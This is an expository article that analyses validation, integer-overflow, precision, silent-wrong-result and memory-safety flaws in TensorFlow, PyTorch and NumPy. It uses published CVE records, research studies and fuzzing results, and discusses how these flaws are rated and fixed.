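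Sometimes a check exists but is wrong. `QuantizeAndDequantizeV2` rounds a tensor to a coarser set of values and converts it back, either separately along the dimension given by the `axis` argument or, if `axis` is −1, for the whole tensor. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29610*, the validation joined two conditions with "or", so it also accepted values below −1. With such an axis, the kernel accessed memory before the start of a block, where an attacker could read or write other data. A correct check requires the axis to be at least −1 and, unless it is −1, smaller than the tensor's rank.

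Yang and colleagues found a similar slip in PyTorch's code for memory that several GPU processes share. A function checks whether a channel number is within capacity, which should be the buffer size divided by the product of the element size and the number of processes. The code lacked the parentheses, so it divided by the element size and then multiplied by the number of processes. This made the limit too high by the square of the number of processes, a factor of 64 for eight processes. In PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs, the same team found a correct check that came too late. The function took a reference to the first message in an error buffer before checking that the buffer existed and held any messages. A search for functions that lack checks would miss all three of these cases.

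The last TensorFlow example, CVE-2021-37689, was in code that optimises a model before it runs. To recognise a particular way of normalising data, the optimiser read the first entry in a list of axes without checking whether the list was empty. The patch, which Lai and colleagues reproduce, makes the optimiser treat an empty list as "no match" and leave that part of the model unchanged. It doesn't need to return an error, because the program can always run the unoptimised version.

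The official weakness types for these flaws rarely name the missing check. *CVE-2021-37676* (2021), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the second `SparseFillEmptyRows` flaw as access to an uninitialised pointer (CWE-824). For the axis flaw, NVD lists two types, an out-of-bounds write from NIST and improper initialisation from GitHub. A tally by CWE type would put these flaws under three headings, although the mistake is much the same in each, and a researcher who looked only at the tally would be unlikely to guess that validation was the problem.

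### Checks that return an error and checks that abort

What a check does when it fails matters nearly as much as whether it exists. TensorFlow's kernels usually validate input with the macro `OP_REQUIRES`. If its condition is false, the kernel stops and returns an "invalid argument" error, which reaches the Python program as an exception. A server can then reject one request and continue with the others. PyTorch's `TORCH_CHECK` also raises an exception. Supermodel Tools' *fbgemm_spmdm_report_error_ Class* reproduces a routine from the EmbeddingBag source file that uses `TORCH_CHECK` to report to the caller which index is out of range and its value.

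TensorFlow also has a macro called `CHECK`, which logs a message and aborts the whole process. Programmers use it for conditions that they believe only a bug in the library could make false. Stopping is reasonable in that case, since continuing with corrupted state may do worse damage. But sometimes a caller's tensor can make the condition false, and the abort then also ends the work of other users in the same process. MITRE catalogues this weakness as CWE-617, reachable assertion. Lai and colleagues mention CVE-2020-26270, in which certain inputs to a recurrent layer (a layer that processes sequences step by step) crashed TensorFlow's CUDA back end. They call it a "query of death", because a single request is enough.

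A developer who fixes an out-of-bounds write by adding a check that crashes the program replaces a memory error with a denial of service. This is still an improvement, because an attacker can no longer read or change other data, but the project may have to publish a second advisory if its threat model treats such crashes as vulnerabilities.

On GPUs the choice is more limited. PyTorch added the bound check for EmbeddingBag on CUDA as an assertion inside the kernel. When it fails, the kernel stops, and the program usually has to restart before it can use the GPU again. This is a nuisance for a research script but close to an abort for a server, although the process may keep running long enough to report what happened.

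### Why eager mode skips some checks

In graph mode, TensorFlow builds a complete plan of the computation before executing it. While building the plan, it has a description of each tensor but often not the data, so each operator has a shape-inference function that works out the output's shape from the inputs' shapes. These functions are a convenient place to reject mismatched tensors early. In eager mode, the default since version 2, TensorFlow runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. The kernel can read the shapes directly from the existing tensors, so TensorFlow skips the shape-inference functions and any checks inside them.

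According to TensorFlow's security policy, eager mode is a tool for development, and the security impact of the skipped checks "should be low" because an attacker would have to control the model to benefit, and anyone who controls a TensorFlow model can run code anyway. The policy still advises against serving models in eager mode, partly because it is slower.

The argument holds if the model fixes the shape of everything that reaches the kernel. It is weaker for a service that passes on tensors whose shape a user chooses, because the user can then influence a kernel's inputs without any control over the model. Graph mode doesn't fully solve the problem either, because shape inference runs before the data arrive, and some shapes are known only once they do. The kernel therefore needs its own checks, and so does the shape-inference code, as the second `SparseFillEmptyRows` advisory shows.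 PyTorch's structured kernels avoid part of this duplication, because the function that computes the output's shape runs on every call.

### How common these flaws are

Lai and colleagues gave a second set of labels to the flaws they could tie to a deep-learning concept (tensors, models, algorithms, datasets or hardware). Of these flaws, 68.95% came from unvalidated tensor properties (size, dimension, rank, shape, value or type) and 28.03% from unvalidated algorithm parameters, such as batch size or filter size.

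The team doesn't give the size of the subset, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Unvalidated algorithm parameters make up 9.65% of all 3,049 flaws and 28.03% of the subset. If the category means the same in both places, the subset is about 34% of the total (0.0965 / 0.2803), or a little over 1,000 flaws. Unvalidated tensor properties would then account for nearly a quarter of all the flaws. Algorithm parameters ranked first overall only because the team had split tensor properties into several types, of which rank and size were the largest.

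Lai and colleagues conclude that validating parameters and tensor properties could neutralise 96.98% of the deep-learning problems, but this is close to true by definition, since they had already labelled those flaws as missing validation. The percentages also seem to come from a chart of the ten most common categories, so they may leave out rarer ones, and TensorFlow supplied most of the sample. The estimate that roughly a third of the flaws belong to the deep-learning subset is more informative than the 96.98% figure within it.

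The same subset shows how missing checks look when sorted by CWE type:

| Flaw type | CWE number | Share of the deep-learning subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked quantity (such as a size or length) in the input | 1284 | 24.17% |
| Input validation missing or wrong, in general | 20 | 21.05% |
| Division by zero | 369 | 19.30% |
| Reachable assertion | 617 | 9.93% |
| Null-pointer dereference | 476 | 8.46% |
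| Write outside the bounds | 787 | 6.25% |
| Read outside the bounds | 125 | 4.96% |

Fewer than half of the flaws fall under the first two types, which concern validation. Most of the others are classified by their consequence. Reachable assertions are nearly as common as out-of-bounds reads and writes combined (11.21%), so in many cases the library detected the bad value but aborted the program instead of returning an error.

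Adding a check was also the most common kind of repair in the sample of Harzevili and colleagues, used for 155 of the 683 flaws (22.6%). Changes to memory management came next with 130 (19%), followed by corrections to program logic with 115 (16.8%) and changes of data type with 101 (14.7%). Of the added checks, 78 test a property of a tensor or array, 39 guard against overflow and 38 against null pointers. TensorFlow has 45 of the tensor checks, PyTorch and NumPy have 14 each, and the other four libraries have 5 between them. But tensor checks make up a similar share of repairs in TensorFlow (18%) and PyTorch (19%), compared with 9% in NumPy.

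Both samples end before February 2023, but the problem persists. For their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues ran two fuzzers on a recent development version of PyTorch. Missing or misplaced preconditions were one of the two main root causes of the bugs the fuzzers found.

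## Integer overflow, division by zero and silently wrong results

A kernel that checks every shape it receives must still calculate with those shapes correctly. To reserve memory for a tensor, a library multiplies the tensor's sizes to get the number of elements, and then multiplies by the number of bytes per element. It calculates similar products to reshape a tensor, divide work among threads and turn an index into an address. Each product has to fit into the integer type that the programmer chose. C++'s ordinary integer type, `int`, has 32 bits on nearly all current machines and holds values up to $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. A table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns has 2.5 billion elements, a number too large for a 32-bit `int`.

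If the true product $P$ is too large, the processor normally keeps only its lowest 32 bits. The program then sees the value

$$w(P) = \left((P + 2^{31}) \bmod 2^{32}\right) - 2^{31}$$

For any $P$ from $2^{31}$ up to just below $2^{32}$, this is simply $P - 2^{32}$, a negative number.

### 346 frames of video

TensorFlow's handling of animated GIF files had this flaw until March 2023. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-25667* (2023), the overflow happened when the number of frames times height, width and colour channels was at least $2^{31}$ and less than $2^{32}$, "for example Full HD screencast of at least 346 frames". A Full HD frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, so the numbers are:

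- one frame has 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 elements;
- 345 frames have 2,146,176,000 elements, which still fits;
- 346 frames have 2,152,396,800 elements, about 4.9 million too many;
- the 32-bit result for 346 frames is 2,152,396,800 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,142,570,496.

At ten frames a second, this is a recording of about 35 seconds. Few programmers would think of that as an extreme input.

A memory allocator may refuse a negative size, and the program then crashes if it uses the missing block without checking. Alternatively, the code may convert the size to an unsigned type, which turns it into a very large number. OSV's *CVE-2023-25667* (2023) reports that this flaw causes a segmentation fault when the program opens the file. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, and an attack requires a user to take part. TensorFlow's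 developers fixed it in versions 2.11.1 and 2.12.0.

Products above $2^{32}$ can be worse, because the wrapped value may be positive again and look reasonable, so a test for negative sizes can miss it. For example, 65,536 × 65,537 is 4,295,032,832, which wraps to 65,536. A library that made this mistake would allocate memory for 65,536 elements, and a kernel that took its loop limits from the two separate sizes would then try to write more than four billion.

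The usual fix for integer overflow is a wider type. Harzevili and colleagues describe a TensorFlow commit that replaced 32-bit variables with 64-bit ones. The program also has to widen the numbers before multiplying them, since storing the product in a 64-bit variable doesn't undo an overflow. Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, reports such a failure in PyTorch's `arange`, which fills a tensor with consecutive numbers. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, tensors slightly longer than $2^{32}$ elements contained zeros from that position onward, without any error, in all four versions Niimi tried. The contributor who proposed a fix traced the failure to an index that the kernel multiplied in 32 bits before widening it.

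Even 64 bits are not always enough. Four sizes of 100,000 have a product of $10^{20}$, while the signed 64-bit limit is about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. No machine could hold such a tensor, but a caller can still ask for one by passing those sizes as the desired output shape, so the library needs a check as well. For positive integers $a$ and $b$ and a limit $M$, the product fits exactly when

$$a \le \left\lfloor \frac{M}{b} \right\rfloor$$

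An overflow check should come before the multiplication. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C++, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove a later test for a negative result.

Integer overflow is a security problem when an outsider can influence the sizes being multiplied and the wrong product determines how much memory the program reserves or where it reads and writes. A service that decodes GIF files from strangers meets both conditions. If the same bug makes a researcher's script fail on their own oversized data, it is an inconvenience, although the consequences of a wrong result can be serious.

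### Cutting 64 bits down to 32

A program can also calculate a size correctly and then lose part of it by storing it in too few bits. TensorFlow's `UnsortedSegmentSum` adds up the entries of a tensor in groups, using a group number that the caller supplies for each entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-16778*, its code for 32-bit group numbers also cut two sizes, the amount of data and the number of groups, from 64 bits to 32. Either size could become negative, as when 3,000,000,000 becomes −1,294,967,296. The code could then access memory outside its block on the heap, the area from which a program reserves memory while it runs.

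Storing the group numbers in 32 bits is sensible, because they take half the memory and there are usually few groups. The mistake was to use the same type for the sizes. This is easy to do by accident in C++, which converts wide integers to narrow ones without a warning unless the developers turn on the relevant compiler warnings.

TensorFlow's developers found the flaw themselves and fixed it in versions 1.15 and 2.0. Their advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-844w-j86r-4x2j* (2019), classifies it as a heap overflow (CWE-122) and an incorrect conversion between numeric types (CWE-681). The advisory calls the flaw "unlikely to be exploitable" and rates its severity low, but OSV's *CVE-2019-16778* (2019), which takes its data from NVD, scores it 9.8 (critical), with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

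The gap between the two ratings is large even for CVE scores. A score of 9.8 describes a memory error that anyone on the network can exploit without help. Triggering this one takes a tensor with more than two billion entries or an output with that many groups, so an attacker needs a program that accepts several gigabytes of data or lets strangers choose the size of its output. The low rating seems more accurate for most users, though a service that exposed the operator directly would have reason to be more careful.

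### Zero and negative sizes

Division by zero works differently for integers and floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation of real numbers. On the x86 processors in most servers, integer division by zero stops the program. On 64-bit ARM processors, it returns zero and the program continues, perhaps with a wrong size. On both, floating-point division by zero usually gives infinity or the special value NaN ("not a number"), and NaN then spreads through nearly every later calculation that uses it.

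Integer division by zero usually comes from a setting, such as a pooling step of zero or splitting a layer's channels into zero groups. It can also come from an empty tensor. When a caller reshapes a tensor and leaves one dimension for the library to infer, the library divides the number of elements by the product of the other sizes. If one of those sizes is zero, so is the divisor. Empty tensors can arise legitimately, for example when a filter finds no matching rows, so the library can't forbid them everywhere and each operator has to handle them separately.

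Harzevili and colleagues found that 17 of their 198 numeric flaws (about 9%) were divisions by zero, including 7 in scikit-learn and 2 in TensorFlow. In the deep-learning subset that Lai and colleagues labelled, the share was nearly a fifth. Both samples include TensorFlow, so the choice of libraries can't fully explain the difference. The later study's broader keyword search probably explains much of it.

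A division by zero that stops the process is a security problem in the same circumstances as an abort from a failed check. It doesn't expose or change other data. A NaN in the output is normally just a wrong answer, though one that is easy to see.

A size can also become negative by subtraction, without any overflow. In CVE-2025-55559, TensorFlow's XLA compiler, which turns a model into faster machine code, calculated a negative output dimension for a convolution layer whose window was incompatible with its input, and the process crashed during compilation. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-55559*, eager mode handled the same operation correctly because it checked the dimensions while running. Red Hat rates the impact as moderate because an attacker could stop the program but not read data or run code.

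### Loss of precision

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. The 32-bit type represents every whole number exactly only up to $2^{24}$, so 16,777,217 is rounded to 16,777,216. The limit is $2^{53}$ for the 64-bit type and 2,048 for the 16-bit type that many models use to save memory. Most of this rounding is harmless, and training tolerates a good deal of it, but some formulas amplify small errors.

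The PyTorch compiler had a flaw of this sort in `polygamma`, a family of functions from statistics and number theory. PyTorch normally uses a more stable formula for $n = 1$, but the compiler generated C++ code that used the general formula, which led to larger errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes 13 of 23 bugs in this code-generation stage to numerical instability or mismatched precision.

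Precision loss becomes a security matter mainly when the rounded number determines a size or an index. PyTorch's `arange` works out how many elements to produce from the start, the end and the step:

$$\text{length} = \left\lceil \frac{\text{end} - \text{start}}{\text{step}} \right\rceil$$

If the code converts the three values to integers too early, an end of 0.9 becomes 0 and the length drops from 1 to 0. A pull request in a copy of PyTorch's issue tracker on Hugging Face addresses a similar case, in which the conversion made the tensor empty. The tensor's recorded shape still matched its contents, so the caller got a wrong answer but no memory error. If the program had reserved memory using the rounded length and filled it using the exact one, it could have written out of bounds.

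The 30 precision flaws in the sample of Harzevili and colleagues are better described as accuracy bugs, except for any that led to a wrong size or a wrong security decision.

### Wrong results that cause no crash

A crash at least shows the user that something went wrong. When an array library returns a wrong matrix, the numbers often look plausible, and the next layer of the model uses them as input.

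Compilers are a common source of such errors. PyTorch's `torch.compile` captures a model's operations as a graph, merges and rearranges them, and generates new code for the CPU or GPU. Each step has to preserve what the original program computed. Li and colleagues looked at 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 57 (19.2%) involved wrong output from compiled models, almost as many as involved crashes. They then studied 116 confirmed cases from a two-year period in detail.

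The largest group, with 25 cases, involved operations that change a tensor in place. When that tensor shares its memory with another, the change should appear in both, but the compiler sometimes failed to account for the sharing. In one example, a program replaced the entries of a view with their absolute values, but the original tensor kept its old entries. Another 5 cases came from reusing an old graph after something relevant had changed. One model should have returned the next entry of a table on each call, but it returned the fourth entry again on the fifth and sixth calls.

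Li and colleagues cite the language model OLMo, whose training failed to converge because of a bug in `torch.compile`, so its developers spent computing time on a model that performed badly.

Very large tensors are another source of wrong results, and the 32-bit limit is involved again. Niimi tested batched matrix multiplication, which multiplies many pairs of matrices in one call, in the PyTorch back end for Apple's GPUs. He compared every result with a 64-bit calculation on the CPU. On PyTorch 2.14.0, 1,285 of 1,596 runs were correct, 214 stopped with an error and 97 returned wrong values with no warning. The same tests all gave correct results on an Nvidia A100.

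The wrong values depended on how the input was stored. With one large contiguous input, every matrix beyond element $2^{32}$ was wrong and matched what the program would compute if the index restarted at zero, so the matrix at position 65,536 came from the data at position 0. With a transposed input, once the output exceeded $2^{32}$ elements, all of it was wrong and matched a calculation that ignored the strides. For one shape, a batch of 65,535 worked, a batch of 65,536 gave an error, and a batch of 65,537 silently gave wrong numbers. A user who got the error and tried a slightly larger batch might think the problem had gone away.

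Niimi tested the effect on a real model, a public classifier that labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. Its attention step, which calculates how strongly each word relates to every other, produces 12 × 512 × 512 = 3,145,728 scores per tweet at a length of 512, so the limit falls inside the 1,366th tweet. In a batch of 2,048, the results for the first 1,365 tweets matched the reference exactly, and those for the remaining 683 were all corrupted. The model labelled 661 of these 683 tweets neutral. Accuracy over the batch fell from 71.3% to 63.9%, a drop that someone could easily blame on the data. When Niimi reordered the batch, the corruption stayed at the same positions and so affected different tweets.

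Some of these failures affect only training. When the inputs were contiguous and the output was just above the limit, the forward result was correct but both gradients were wrong for the matrices beyond the limit, so a user who compared only the model's outputs would have missed the error.

Bugs like these survive partly because tests at this size need so much memory. One 32-bit floating-point tensor with $2^{32}$ elements takes 17 GB, and PyTorch's developers have said that their Apple test machines can't allocate one. Comparing two GPU back ends is a common way to find wrong results, but it isn't fully reliable here, since `arange` was wrong on both. Niimi's remedy is a guard that stops any operation on Apple GPUs involving $2^{32}$ or more elements. It would have stopped all 481 silent failures in the sweeps across eleven PyTorch versions, along with 630 of 4,095 correct runs.

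### Should a wrong result have a CVE number?

In September 2025, MITRE published CVE records for several results of this kind. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025) concerns `PairwiseDistance`, a PyTorch function that measures how far apart two vectors are, and states that it "produces incorrect results" when "eager is used", meaning without compilation. The person who reported it, shaoyuyoung, in *CVE-2025-46148*, gives the opposite account, in which the compiled version is wrong. The test results in the Hugging Face copy of the original issue support the reporter:

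| Calculation | First distance | Second distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit reference | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |
| Eager mode | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |
| Compiled | 23.1078 | 21.4387 |

The official description may come from a misreading of the phrase "outputs incorrect results with eager" in the issue's title. Anyone who relied on the record and switched from eager mode to the compiler would have moved from the correct version to the faulty one.

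According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55556* (2025), TensorFlow 2.18.0 gave random results when it compiled an embedding. CISA assigned it CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code", which covers deliberately planted code. Nothing in the description suggests planted code, and CISA may have confused "embedded" with "embedding". Snyk's *Incorrect Calculation Affecting tensorflow package, versions [0,]* (2025) uses CWE-682, incorrect calculation, which fits much better, and lists no fixed version.

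A third record, OSV's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025), describes inconsistent results from `FractionalMaxPool2d` under `torch.compile` before PyTorch 2.7.0. This operator chooses its pooling regions at random, so some variation between runs is normal, and the one-line description leaves open whether the reporter allowed for that. The severity ratings in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46148* and OSV's *CVE-2025-55556* (2025) disagree even about what kind of harm a wrong answer does:

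| Flaw and source of the rating | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-46148, CVE Program | Low | None | None | 5.3 |
| CVE-2025-46148, Red Hat | None | Low | None | 4.0 |
| CVE-2025-46150, OSV | Low | None | None | 5.3 |
| CVE-2025-55556, OSV | None | Low | Low | 6.5 |

It is hard to see how a wrong distance would reveal a secret, so Red Hat's choice of integrity seems right.

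The case for treating such bugs as vulnerabilities rests on that idea of integrity. People use model outputs to make decisions, and shaoyuyoung argues that wrong outputs could lead to dangerous decisions. For example, some face-recognition systems accept a person if the distance between two vectors is below a threshold. With a threshold of 22, the second pair in the table above would fail in eager mode, at 22.64, and pass when compiled, at 21.44. A second argument is that a CVE may be the only warning companies get, because they scan their software for CVE numbers but rarely read PyTorch's issue tracker, and an error that causes no crash gives them no other sign.

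The main argument against counting wrong output as a vulnerability is that a vulnerability needs someone who can exploit it. In the attack described in the report on `PairwiseDistance`, a hacker asks for the model to be compiled, but anyone who can decide how a service compiles its models already has a good deal of control over it. For everyone else, the calculation is wrong with or without an attacker, and an attacker would still have to find inputs for which the error helps. If wrong output alone were enough, all 116 bugs that Li and colleagues studied would qualify, and security teams would have to sort through many more records that involve no attack.

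The argument against assigning a CVE is stronger for CVE-2025-46148. If a face-recognition product accepted strangers because of the error, that product would have a vulnerability, but the evidence would have to come from the product itself. A CVE for the library function alone implies a risk that nobody has demonstrated, and this one also gives the wrong mode.

The type of flaw in CVE-2025-55556 depends on where the random numbers come from. Wiz's *CVE-2025-55556*, an AI-generated summary that needs confirming, attributes them to a lookup outside a table with a single row, and says the uncompiled model returned zero for the same lookup. If the compiled code read memory next to the table, this would be an ordinary out-of-bounds read, and the output could contain someone else's data. The 6.5 score is based on no effect on confidentiality. If the values came from anywhere else, the flaw would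 be a wrong answer to an invalid request.

Niimi's wrapped index raises a similar concern, although the paper treats it as a correctness problem. Some of the wrong matrices were computed from data at another position in the batch. If a server combined different customers' requests in a batch of that size, one customer's result could depend on another's input, which would be a confidentiality problem even if unintended. The affected back end runs on Apple computers, which seldom serve many customers at once, and Niimi reports no such incident.

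## Memory leaks, races and GPU memory errors

A kernel can check its inputs and calculate every size correctly and still misuse memory. It may never release a block, release it too early, read it before it is initialized, or read it while another thread is changing it. These mistakes depend on the order of events, so they are hard to spot in any single line of code. On a GPU, even an out-of-bounds access may produce no error message.

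### Counting references by hand

The Python interpreter keeps reference counts for Python code, but programmers who write C extensions have to adjust them by hand, because the C compiler has no built-in support for Python's objects. The macro `Py_INCREF` raises an object's count by one, and `Py_DECREF` lowers it by one and frees the object if the count reaches zero.

The Python documentation's *Using the C API* explains the rules in terms of ownership. Code that owns a reference must eventually call `Py_DECREF`, store the reference somewhere that takes over responsibility for it, or pass it to other code. Code that borrows a reference doesn't have to release it, but must stop using it once the owner has released it.

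The ownership rules differ from function to function, and the compiler checks none of them. Most functions that return an object transfer ownership to the caller, but the one that fetches an item from a list returns a borrowed reference. Most functions that receive an object borrow it, but the one that puts an item into a list takes ownership, even if it fails. *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications* (2026) attributes many logic errors in such code to wrong assumptions about what functions on the other side of the language boundary do.

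Harzevili and colleagues describe a typical case in NumPy, involving a slice object, which is Python's description of a range of positions such as "elements 2 to 10". The leak happens in three steps:

1. A C function creates the slice. Its count is one, and the function owns that reference.
2. The function finishes with the slice.
3. The function returns without calling `Py_DECREF`. Nothing in the program can reach the slice any more, but its count is still one, so Python never frees it.

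The fix is to call `Py_DECREF` once, after the last use. According to the Python documentation, a C function called from Python must return a reference it owns, and the caller then becomes responsible for it. Harzevili and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a function should lower the reference count of an object it is about to return. If a function released its only reference and then returned the object, its caller would receive memory that Python had already freed, which is worse than a leak.

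Python's cycle detector, which finds groups of objects that refer only to each other, can't detect a forgotten decrement, because it looks the same as a real reference from elsewhere in the program. Error handling adds more chances to forget, because a function that stops early must still release everything it owns.

### When a slow leak becomes a denial of service

If each call leaks $\ell$ bytes, a server makes $r$ such calls per second and $M$ bytes are free, the memory lasts for

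$$T = \frac{M}{\ell\, r}$$

A slice object takes about 56 bytes in 64-bit Python. If each call leaked one, a server with 16 GB free and 1,000 calls per second would run out of memory in a little over three days, so weekly restarts would be too infrequent. If each call leaked a one-megabyte array instead, the server would last 16 seconds. An attacker who can reach the leaking call can shorten these times by sending more requests, which raises $r$, and sometimes by sending larger ones, which raises $\ell$.

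Some reference-count mistakes lose no memory. NumPy's *BUG: Fix small valgrind-found issues* fixes problems found with Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program's memory use. Its developer wrote that one missing decrement "only leaks references". This can happen when the program would keep the object until it exits anyway. A study that counts missing decrements from the code alone would include this one.

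### Memory released too early or never filled

A reference count that is too low leads to use after free. The Python documentation gives an example from Python's own history, in which a C function borrowed a reference to the first item of a list and then replaced the second item. This released the old second item, whose clean-up method could run any Python code, including code that deleted the first item. The function would then use freed memory. The fix is for the function to hold its own reference to the first item for as long as it needs it.

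Use-after-free errors are rarer than memory leaks but more dangerous, because the program may read or damage unrelated data, as with an out-of-bounds access. Harzevili and colleagues found six cases among the 683 flaws they studied, four in NumPy and one each in TensorFlow and SciPy.

A double free happens when a program releases the same block of memory twice, for example because two pieces of code are both written to free it. The second release can corrupt the allocator's records of which memory is free, though many allocators now detect this and abort the process. Harzevili and colleagues list double free among their memory flaws, but their breakdown by library has no column for it. Its four columns account for all 226 memory flaws, so double frees were either absent or counted under another type.

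Uninitialised memory is memory that a program has reserved but not yet filled. NumPy's `empty` function returns an array of uninitialised memory because filling it with zeros would waste time if the caller is about to overwrite it. If the caller fills only part of the array, the rest contains whatever the process last stored there, and a server could send that old data to a user. Harzevili and colleagues classified 54 flaws as use of an uninitialised resource, but traced most of them to mistakes other than a missing initialisation. They gave that as the root cause of only nine, seven of them in mlpack.

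f2py, NumPy's tool for calling Fortran code from Python, provides a small public example. It generates C code, and the release notes for NumPy 1.22.2 list a change that stops this code from triggering a compiler warning about variables that receive a value on some paths through the code but not on others.

Deeply nested data can also exhaust the stack, the limited area of memory where a program keeps track of its active function calls. A routine that calls itself to handle each level of nesting uses more of the stack each time, and a long chain of operations in a computation graph can have very many levels. Python limits the depth and raises an exception, but C++ has no such limit, so the process usually crashes with a segmentation fault. Harzevili and colleagues attribute 13 flaws, eight of them in TensorFlow, to tensors or graphs that grew too deep for the stack or for a buffer. In NumPy's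 CVE-2021-33430, for example, an array with more than 32 dimensions could overflow a buffer meant for fewer. Developers can set a maximum depth, or replace the recursion with a loop that keeps its list of pending work on the heap.

### Races and deadlocks

Races occur because the libraries run many operations at once. For example, PyTorch releases Python's global lock during a computation, so another Python thread may change a tensor while the kernel is reading it. If the thread changes an index after the kernel has checked it but before the kernel uses it, the kernel uses a value it never checked.

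Reference counts have the same problem. The Python documentation describes a C function that borrows a reference, releases the global lock while it waits for input or output, and then uses the reference. Another thread may have deleted the object during the wait. Python 3.13 added an optional build without the global lock, in which extension code has to protect its own shared data at all times.

A deadlock needs two locks, such as one of the library's own locks and Python's global lock. If a C++ thread holds the library's lock while waiting for the global lock, and a Python thread holds the global lock while waiting for the library's, neither can continue. In a server, every request that needs either lock then hangs.

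Of the 683 flaws in the Harzevili sample, 47 were races or deadlocks, but the team attributed only 30 flaws to faulty locking. At least 17 of the races and deadlocks therefore had another recorded cause, such as operations running in the wrong order. Developers fixed 25 flaws by changing the locking, sometimes by removing a lock. The counts probably understate the problem, because a race may cause a failure only once in thousands of runs, which makes it hard to reproduce and fix.

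### NumPy's own CVE records

NumPy has few CVE records, and its maintainers reject most of those about memory. (A record about loading pickled files concerns code execution instead.) The oldest of the five discussed here, CVE-2017-12852, is the endless loop in the padding function that Xiao and colleagues listed. NumPy fixed it in version 1.13.3, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2017-1* (2017). Debian's *CVE-2017-12852* rates the security impact as negligible, and Red Hat closed Sampaio's (2017) bug report without fixing the bug.

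MITRE published the other four on the same day, 17 December 2021.

CVE-2021-33430 is the overflow with more than 32 dimensions. NVD's *CVE-2021-33430* scores it 5.3 and marks it as disputed. The maintainers replied that triggering it takes complicated structured dtypes (element types made up of several fields), and that a user who can supply these can probably already exhaust the memory, but they fixed it anyway. NVD lists only versions 1.9.0 to 1.9.3 as affected. Debian's *CVE-2021-33430* also lists 1.19.5 as vulnerable, so a scanner that relied on NVD's range would miss that version.

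CVE-2021-41496 also concerns f2py, whose C code could overflow a buffer when given an array with a negative dimension. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-41496* (2021), the maintainers said that only an already privileged user, or NumPy itself, could create such an array. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-41496* (2021) lists patched packages for several releases despite the dispute. Debian's *CVE-2021-41496* links to the upstream fix but still lists all Debian NumPy packages as vulnerable, and calls the issue unimportant.

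CVE-2021-41495 is a missing check in the code behind `numpy.sort`. A function that copies a dtype returns a null pointer if memory runs out, and the caller did not test for this. That was a mistake, since the Python documentation recommends testing a pointer where it first arrives from a function that can fail. But the maintainers pointed out that memory would have to run out at exactly that moment, which an attacker could hardly arrange. NIST later changed its rating from easy to attack without an account to hard to attack and requiring an account (NVD, *CVE-2021-41495*). NumPy 1.22.2 included a review of how its code handles that function's return values, but Debian's *CVE-2021-41495* still lists version 2.3.5 as vulnerable.

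The weakest of the five is CVE-2021-34141, an incomplete string comparison in the code that interprets dtype names. NVD's *CVE-2021-34141* first gave it the highest impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 9.8. Two weeks later, NIST reduced this to a low impact on availability alone. MITRE added a "disputed" label that day and removed it the next, though the entry still quotes the maintainers calling the bug "completely harmless". Red Hat's *CVE-2021-34141* scores it 2.2, because an attacker would first have to run their own Python code to reach the faulty comparison.

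In the discussion on NumPy's *Insecure string comparison (incomplete comparison) in _convert_from_str of descriptor.c*, maintainers complained that nobody had contacted them privately before the record appeared, although the project's main page explains how to. The fix removed an old feature, so the developers could not apply it to earlier versions, and organisations required to clear every CVE had to upgrade.

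The maintainers' objections seem mostly right, because someone who can pass arbitrary dtypes to NumPy can usually already run Python code in the same process. All four records from 2021 describe real defects, but the number of CVEs in NumPy is a poor measure of how exposed its users are.

### Why a GPU may give no error

On a GPU, as on a CPU, an out-of-bounds access causes a fault only if the address lies outside the memory that the process may use. Deep-learning frameworks make such faults less likely. PyTorch, for example, reserves large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among tensors, because asking the driver for memory each time would be slow. An access just past the end of one tensor therefore often lands in another, where the hardware treats the address as valid.

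The CPU launches a GPU kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the GPU detects a fault, the error appears only at a later call, possibly in unrelated code. If the GPU doesn't detect the fault, the program continues with corrupted data, which could include the model's weights.

*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an out-of-bounds write on a GPU could in principle also change the program itself. A GPU's global memory, which all its threads share, holds the kernel's instructions as well as data. CPUs normally forbid memory that is both writable and executable, but GPUs do not.

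### What GPU-Fuzz found

GPU-Fuzz is a fuzzer that looks for such errors. It varies the settings of individual operators, including tensor shapes, window sizes, strides and padding, where many earlier tools vary the structure of whole networks. The settings have to fit together. For a convolution with input size $H_{in}$, padding $P$, dilation $D$ (the spacing between the points of the window), window size $K$ and stride $S$, the output size is

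$$H_{out} = \frac{H_{in} + 2P - D(K-1) - 1}{S} + 1$$

Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such constraints for 13 operators from the documentation, working separately and then comparing results. GPU-Fuzz generates test settings with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. On its own, a solver tends to return similar solutions, so after each one GPU-Fuzz picks a setting at random and rules out its current value. It also rules out values with the same hash (a number calculated from the value), which moves the search further from the previous solution. It then runs the same settings in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu.

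Because most GPU memory errors are invisible to the program, GPU-Fuzz runs every test under Nvidia's compute-sanitizer, which monitors a kernel's memory accesses and reports invalid ones. This revealed 13 previously unknown bugs:

| Framework | Operation | Problem | How it appeared without the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2D transposed convolution | Out-of-bounds write | GPU library error |
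| PyTorch | Sparse batched matrix multiplication | Misaligned write | Silent |
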